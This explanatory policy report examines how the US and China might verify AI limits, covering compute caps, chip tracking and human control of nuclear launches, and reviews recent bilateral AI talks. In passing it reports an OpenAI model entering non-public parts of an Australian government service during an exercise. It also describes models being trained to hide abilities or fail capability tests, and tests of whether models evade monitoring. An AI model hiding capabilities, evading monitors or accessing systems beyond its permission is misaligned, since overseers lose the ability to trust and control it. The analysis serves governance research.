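The orbital ban partly avoided this problem. Spaceflights were public, so before either side had deployed a bomb in orbit, each knew that the other could. Neither hurried to do so because the weapon was of little use. A frontier model can go into service soon after training, so governments may have much less time between learning what a rival can do and facing the finished system.

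It is uncertain how visible AI progress will remain. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly public because companies want to attract customers and investors. If so, Washington and Beijing could see how close the race was, and the leader might decide that its advantage would not last. But Shaw and colleagues note that some companies have begun to restrict the release of their models. If the strongest systems stay inside laboratories, the leader may again learn too late how close its rival is.

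The nuclear age also offers a reason to prepare before governments are ready to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. Most of those proposals still failed. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss restraint on AI before it becomes part of nuclear and biological weapons work. Shaw and colleagues report that the organisers later published seven principles, one of which calls for meaningful human control over nuclear use. Such work could give governments a text to start from after a scare, but it can't make them want to use it.

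### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

The review by Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the race to build the first bomb, while others look at deterrence, international agreements or the regulation of nuclear power. The "nuclear analogy" is therefore many different comparisons. Showing that AI is unlike uranium, for example, does not show that AI accidents happen differently from nuclear power accidents.

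The most common criticisms of the analogy are the differences already described: AI has many civilian uses, it is hard to detect, private companies dominate it, and it changes quickly. Hatz accepts these criticisms but argues that the analogy can still be useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

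This defence is reasonable for historians but weaker for policymakers. If differences count as lessons just as similarities do, no evidence could show that the analogy was unhelpful. Making a proposal easier to discuss also doesn't make it more likely to work. The review covers only English-language works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it can't show whether the same researchers would have learned more from aviation or disease control. It does mention the problem of relying on a single historical case and possible bias in the records.

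Daley calls the analogy to AI "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history can suggest what to ask about detection, secrecy and cheating, but the answers for AI may be quite different. Lamberth and Scharre prefer to compare military AI with the industrial technology of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on new weapons, with modest results. They tried to restrict particular weapons, such as submarines and poison gas, but none of their treaties was meant to stop the spread of the engines and chemistry behind them. A launch rule resembles those narrow limits, whereas a cap on AI training would restrict the underlying technology.

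## How could rivals check an AI agreement without an international inspectorate?

Before two governments can check a limit on AI, they have to decide what to count, and the quantities that are easiest to count have the least to do with the danger. Inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles, and a meter can measure a data centre's electricity, but the same chips and power can be used for a weather forecast or a forbidden model. Training compute is closer to what a cap would restrict, but inspectors can't observe it directly and have to calculate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Governments worry most about what a model can do, which is harder still to measure. A rule on nuclear launches depends on whether a person really makes the decision, which inspectors can't simply count.

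### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 two American AI companies argued in public about what to measure. They were discussing how developers could slow down together, but a treaty with China would have to settle the same question. In November *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the article the company's most important publication in a while, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

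A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

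Under that rule a developer gains by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model would have infinite perplexity if it never predicted the letter Z. An auditor would notice that at once, but the trick also works on a smaller scale. If a developer trained a model with a perplexity of 8 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in eight, its perplexity would rise to 9, although it would predict the other 99 tokens as well as before. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's article doesn't name a third party.

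Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's figures. His main objection is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison behind this objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, about 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

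Anthropic competes with OpenAI and used its own version of the ability index, but the losses are OpenAI's, and Pachocki had already listed this weakness himself. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much this weakness matters, using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their abilities improved about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

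Kaplan would instead combine a score of a model's abilities after all training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. But abilities also change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the research nonprofit METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. And an American company might let an American auditor read its training data, but Washington and Beijing would each be showing the other's experts the material they would most like to steal.

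### How long would a forbidden training run take?

A cap on training compute avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how well a model performs. The total *C* depends on the number of chips *N*, the operations *s* that each can do per second, the share *u* of that speed that they achieve in practice, and the time *t*:

*C* = *N* · *s* · *u* · *t*

Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ operations. If 100,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but run at 40 percent of that speed, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the cap in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. A million such chips would need about 29 days.

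Both the chips and the cap in this example are out of date. The chip speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second roughly matches the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The later B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ at the same precision. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers, according to a Chinese technology news site (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

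The times below assume that the chips achieve 40 percent of full speed.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁷ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 B200s | 7 years | 257 days | 26 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 129 days | 13 days | 31 hours |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre every 90 days and the operator can't predict the dates. A run of 289 days would coincide with at least three visits. A run of 29 days would have about a one in three chance of coinciding with one, and a run of 13 days about one in seven. If the operator knew the dates, either of the shorter runs could fit between visits. Detecting a run after it ends is of limited use, because a finished model is easy to copy. Occasional visits might therefore be enough for the old figures, but the new ones require continuous monitoring.

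A lower cap also means that small sites could violate it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls McCandlish's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract attention may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that McCandlish had said only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

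The parties would also have to agree on which operations to include. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on later training and on models that generate data for other models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and use by outside customers. This would be less wasteful, but a party could cheat by labeling forbidden work as exempt.

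### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into two jobs: confirming that declared work on AI chips is what the owner claims, and making sure there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The six "layers" of checks it proposes are security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that record things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could do both jobs, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. The layers are meant to catch violations that use thousands of chips for months, and most of the technical ones don't yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined government.

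| Method | What it could detect | What it exposes | Ready now? | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and outside estimates of power use | Large data centres and their cooling equipment | Little that rivals can't already see | Yes, but only as a supplement | Use small or disguised sites |
| Chip records | Chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Suppliers and total computing power | Partly | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
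| Location checks | Chips that have moved | Each chip's rough location | New | Steal the key that identifies the chip |
| Security features in chips | Which programs the chips ran | Code and data, unless the records stay encrypted | Some versions, not secure enough | Tamper with the chip or its design |
| Taps between chips | Data that doesn't match the declared work | Possibly the model itself | No | Disguise the data or route it round the tap |
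| Power meters and other sensors on site | More work than the owner declared | How busy the site is | No | Understate how efficiently the chips run |
| Visits | The number and type of chips | The site's layout and security | Yes | Use another site, or wait until the visitors leave |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Anything the staff reveal | Yes, with uncertain results | Tell few people and pick loyal ones |
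| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Whatever the spies find | Yes, with uncertain results | Ordinary secrecy |

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden site may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Few factories can make advanced chips, so monitors could register each chip as it leaves the factory. They would then use cameras and visits to confirm that the chip stays in the data centre its owner declared.

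The United States has already had trouble keeping track of chips. It has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. A joint system might do better, since the United States was acting without China's help, but the 5,000 chips in the example above are only about one percent of the number smuggled.

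The same example shows why satellites can only supplement other checks. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts. The large cooling equipment and power lines at such a site are hard to hide from above. But 5,000 chips need only ten megawatts, which would not look unusual at a factory.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the answer to make the chip seem further from the server, but couldn't speed it up to make the chip seem nearer. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could use another machine near the server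 to answer for a chip that had moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as novel but not invasive, and site visits as established but invasive.

### Watching what the chips do

Monitors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre logs every job and monitors verify the log, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours. If monitors can account for all but 5 percent, the remaining 3.6 million could supply about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A cheat using only those hours each month would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only two months to reach 10²⁵. A low cap on operations therefore requires far more accurate accounting than a high one.

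Monitors could check a log by rerunning some of the computations it records. If 5 percent of the entries were false, checking 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the monitors would need the owner's code, data and model, so both teams of researchers want the work done in a small data centre that the two sides secure together, to keep either from taking the other's secrets.

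Repeating a computation doesn't always produce identical results, even when the operator is honest, and Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could write code specifically to pass the check. An operator could also understate how well its chips perform. If it claimed that they achieved 30 percent of full speed when they actually achieved 40, a quarter of its capacity would go unreported. A power meter could expose this only if engineers had good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use.

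A tap between the chips would provide more direct evidence, and engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an easier location, on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Recordings there could help verify declared work, but the method isn't meant to find hidden chips.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest making some chips physically unsuited to training. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to it. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, one full set of corrections takes up two terabytes, at two bytes per number, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a slow one to the outside could still answer customers' questions but could hardly take part in a large training run. Inspectors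 could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check. So would the growing share of training in which models mostly generate text, because text fits through a slow link.

Security features inside the chips could provide the most complete record, but each government would have to trust whoever designed and made them. Some features could also enforce a rule by blocking a chip from working. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such block, but few governments would want their economies to depend on chips that a rival had a say in switching off.

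### Visitors and insiders

Washington and Beijing could begin visits without any new technology. Each could send its own inspectors, as under New START, so they would not need an international agency. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers visits feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Visits would reveal less about the models than a tap would, but a visitor who sees the power supply and the guards also learns how to sabotage the site.

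Visits to declared sites can help even if a state has a secret one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state cheating with a small hidden data centre would still want to use the large monitored ones, which have most of the computing power. Reviewers could look there for training methods that seem to come from undeclared research, but they could not stop the state from using those methods on its hidden chips.

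Interviews would require more of the host than New START did, since its inspectors could question only their escorts. Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Solid evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from a defector, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. AI might make secrets easier to keep, because a project needs fewer people when AI does more of its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, along with two other measures, and having independent evaluators check the numbers. Rival states would also need someone to check the figure for AI's share of research.

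Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI inspector that both sides trust. It could examine a model and its training in full and report only whether they comply with the agreement, which is the role Coe and Vaynman wanted a third party to play. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector. That would mean checking an AI system for hidden behaviour, which is part of the problem the inspector was meant to solve.

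### Can visits replace missing instruments?

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, object in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors' neutron readings, which trained experts on either side could repeat and judge by the same standard. Interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

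Scher and Thiergart reply that access can often substitute for technology. Access works well for checking chips, which are physical objects, and fairly well for compute if inspectors can also see the logs. It works less well for a model's abilities. Inspectors inside a data centre can't tell by looking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would have to test it, confirm it was the model the developer really used, and rule out that the developer had trained it to fail the test. Secure areas inside some existing chips can run a test without showing either side the other's secrets, but they may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

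Governments could avoid the objection by limiting only chips or compute, but they would again be relying on a measure that may miss the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model used fewer operations than a set limit doesn't prove that the limit addresses the risk.

Inspectors can make up for poor instruments with greater access, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a state is most likely to refuse inspection when inspectors need to see a great deal. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will for an agreement, and most of the methods they describe would take years to develop.

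*Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), suggests that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centres to reopen. This seems right, because an idle data centre uses little power and is much easier to check than one that runs only permitted work. Better tools may therefore affect how much ordinary AI use the parties would have to give up more than whether they could check an agreement at all. But a shutdown would be so expensive that few governments would choose it unless they were badly frightened.

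### Can anyone check that a person decides?

Inspectors checking a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control would have almost nothing to count. The same computers might run software that advises a commander or software that acts alone, and an operator could switch between them after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection would have to cover the whole nuclear command system, and no nuclear power is likely to agree to that, because what the inspectors learned could help their government cut a rival's leaders off from their weapons. Nuclear and conventional command systems are also becoming harder to separate. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces and use AI to speed up commanders' decisions includes nuclear command and control.

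A government could offer partial evidence, such as letting visitors see that a launch crew has to turn keys by hand. That would show that a person takes part at that site, but not that the person has enough time or information to refuse, and engineers could later add a way to bypass the keys. Insiders may be the best source of evidence. Western analysts learned how Perimeter, the partly automatic Soviet system, worked largely from people who had been involved with it, and only after the Cold War.

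Governments would therefore probably have to accept the promise without verification, as Kennedy did with the orbital ban. Cheating would again bring little advantage, but it would be even harder to detect than in 1963, because a command system could become fully automatic with no outward sign. An unverified promise would not protect the other side from a war that such a system started by mistake.

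Refusing a rival's promise would not protect a state either. Accepting it does little harm as long as the state keeps up its own precautions, and the promise might do some good inside the government that makes it. An officer who wanted to automate a launch would have to argue against the leader's public promise, as an American officer who wanted nuclear-armed satellites after 1963 would have had to.

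## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this promise. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and an American official has described a wider understanding on military AI. None of this limits the AI models either country may build.

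### From Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

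In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But when Biden and Xi met in Peru that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American text that Lonergan quotes. The United States had already adopted this policy on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

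The AI talks then lapsed until an American model led the two countries to revive them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. The company let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In mid-May President Trump met Xi in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In July Lin Jian, a ministry spokesman, said China was ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

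When Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, he made a more specific proposal that each government alert the other to AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described talks between the two countries' AI teams, held alongside the trade consultations, as "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline, according to 北京日报's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

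The two governments confirmed a channel two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text "in" November. Both call it the "next" exchange, presumably because they count the talks in New York as an earlier one. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

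The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text still uses "AI", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

### Who answers, and what counts as an incident?

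By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they had to report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The short hotline agreement of June 1963 settled more. It specified the cable route and the machines at each end, and it made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The link was working about ten weeks later.

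An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The September texts leave unclear whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like this. China had no obvious stake in the Australian case, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing might have taken it for American espionage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

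The channel would also need people who could tell the difference quickly. Bessent and He are economic officials, and the talks grew partly out of trade consultations. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the dialogue. Cai would bring authority, but they think both delegations also need technical experts. Both sides would also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

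It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Neither government had announced a date by November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The two leaders did discuss AI there, so either government could call that the promised exchange, though it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

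### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC about a more important agreement. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

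The first of those rules covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only the start of a major operation. Under the second, a commander could order an attack and leave the choice of targets to machines. Neither rule defines "involved", so even a rushed approval of a computer's plan might count as involvement. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it required human "control".

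Beijing did not confirm either rule in its account of the meeting. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This general statement did not mention the armed forces, and Xinhua attributed it to Xi alone. The Chinese account of the September summit contained a similar line. On 25 November Chinese media reported a speech in which Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, appealed in general terms for responsible use of AI and unmanned systems in conflict.

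Earlier American announcements are mixed evidence for how far to trust Bessent's version. He was right about the incident channel, which Beijing confirmed within days. But the White House announced an agreement on the term "super intelligence", which Beijing described as respecting an American preference. The leaders probably discussed human control of military AI without Xi objecting. It is much less certain whether Xi accepted a rule, or which one.

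### The declaration with Russia

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the third of its four points, the leaders recognised the paramount importance of "the principle of state consent and respect for immunities of State officials" and added that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

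In their point about consent, the leaders were objecting to the International Criminal Court, which claims jurisdiction over officials whose governments never accepted it. None of the three countries belongs to the court, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. The leaders were not discussing AI, so their statement is only indirect evidence of how they would receive an AI inspectorate. Still, it would be odd for governments that call consent paramount to create one that could act without it.

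The declaration does not mention AI or outer space, and it sets no limits on weapons. The omission of space is striking because it came so soon after the Western warnings about Sputnik-S, and the three leaders could have reaffirmed Article IV in a sentence.

The White House also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), so the two governments were able to issue a joint text on nuclear war that day. A sentence on military AI would have been no longer than that text, and its absence is another reason to be cautious about Bessent's account.

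### Measured against 1963

In her article of 6 November, Lonergan judged the September steps to be confidence-building measures, not arms control. Two weeks later, Bessent described limits on how armed forces may use weapons, which would come closer to arms control. But arms control requires an agreed limit, and the two governments have published none on military AI beyond their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

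| | Orbit, 1963 | Nuclear decisions, 2024 | AI incidents, September 2026 | Military AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two separate statements, which each side showed the other in advance, and a UN resolution | One sentence that both leaders affirmed | Nearly identical texts | Bessent's account, with no joint text |
| Precision | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Covers one decision but leaves "human control" undefined | No definition of an incident | "Major" and "involved" undefined |
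| Domestic backing | Kennedy overruled the military's objections | Already American policy | Both leaders, though Trump doubts new guardrails | Both leaders, according to Bessent |
| Follow-up | A treaty within four years | AI talks lapsed until 2026 | Exchange due in November, outcome unclear | None announced |

The 2024 statement most resembles the promises of 1963, because it names one act that neither government wanted to commit and it needed no inspectors. But the American promise of 1963 depended on Soviet restraint. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that neither side's policy on nuclear decisions depended on the other's, the 2024 statement has no such condition. It may not need one, since an automatic launch system would endanger the country that built it. The same arrangement would not work for a limit that a government wanted to escape.

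Washington also prepared more thoroughly in 1963, when officials decided what "weapons of mass destruction" covered before they went ahead. The United States and China may have privately agreed on what "incident" means, but there is no public record of a similar definition.

Trump and Xi have another chance to publish something clearer in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, and it could include AI.

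### Why Washington hesitates

Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that month he had said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes this can still want a warning system, since an accidental crisis would not help anyone win, but he would have little reason to accept a cap.

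Bessent wants to cooperate with China and also stay ahead of it. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These aims are compatible as long as the two sides only exchange information, but they would conflict if China asked for restraint on American models in return for restraint on its own.

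Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg expect China to sign an AI agreement and cheat, and they treat its recent conduct as evidence of bad faith. In July 2025 China's premier proposed a global plan for governing AI. That November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, including some government agencies. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign shows that Beijing's public support for AI governance has not stopped Chinese hackers from using AI to spy. But great powers, including the United States, spy while they negotiate, and no agreement between the two countries prohibited the campaign.

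Their other historical warning applies more directly to a dialogue that sets no limits. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries shared nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Experts who explain how they test whether a model will help make biological weapons might similarly reveal how to get that help. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That would reduce the danger but make the early meetings less useful.

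### Why Beijing is suspicious

China has its own reasons to want the talks. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. After the September summit, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, presented the dialogue as a way to make AI a force for good and spread its benefits. A regular dialogue also treats China as America's equal, and Xi's talk of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" suggests he values that.

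In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not government policy, and China is still racing to catch up. But because the journal is written mainly for the party's own officials, the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials talk about AI safety only to slow Americans down.

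Beijing can fear AI and still distrust limits that a stronger rival proposes. In 1963 China denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a fraud that would preserve the nuclear monopoly of the countries already testing, and the next year it exploded its first bomb. It signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, two months after finishing its own tests. For years it has answered calls to limit its nuclear forces by saying that the United States and Russia, with far larger arsenals, should cut theirs first. Other countries also prefer limits that require them to give up little, as the superpowers did with the orbital ban. By the same logic, China would resist a cap on AI while behind and become more interested after catching up, when Washington might be losing interest.

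American chip controls strengthen this suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), Guo accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to go after China's high-tech industry. Asked the day before about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles on AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents' friendly meeting left the chip dispute unresolved.

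### Should the dialogue negotiate limits?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes the dialogue will produce agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines, for example on AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation.

MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the first talks. They want specialists from both countries to compare how they find and reduce a few technical risks, such as help with biological weapons or errors that could cripple a power grid. Borrowing a term from Sheehan, they call for "parallel" actions, in which neither government adopts a safeguard only because the other has agreed to do the same. Red lines might come later, after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Export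 controls, access to American models and China's support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, would stay off the agenda.

The history of the orbital ban supports part of this advice, since Moscow had to stop linking the ban to American bases before the two sides could agree. Keeping chips out of the AI talks follows the same approach, and McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, also favours it. But the separation is harder to maintain for AI. The United States could agree to ban bombs from orbit without giving up its bases in Europe. Chips largely determine how capable a country's AI can be, so Beijing may find it artificial to discuss the dangers of powerful models separately from American restrictions on the chips needed to build them.

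The history also shows that when governments act purely in parallel, each adopting only the safeguards it would have chosen anyway, talks can spread good ideas but can't change whether they race or hold back. Under a cap on training, each side would hold back only if it expected the other to do so, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude that kind of bargain.

Their modest version could still affect a later negotiation by changing what each government believes about the danger. In the earlier game with a risk of disaster, restraint made sense only for a government that thought the risk was high enough, and shared test results could change its estimate. Each government might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, but if both teams could run the same tests on the same model, neither would have to trust the other's results. They could start with China's leading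 models, almost all of which are open.

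## Would an AI agreement need an international authority after all?

The United States and China have not agreed to anything about AI that takes decisions away from either government. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to let a world body make decisions about atomic energy. Some people now want a similar body for AI.

### An owner for the atom

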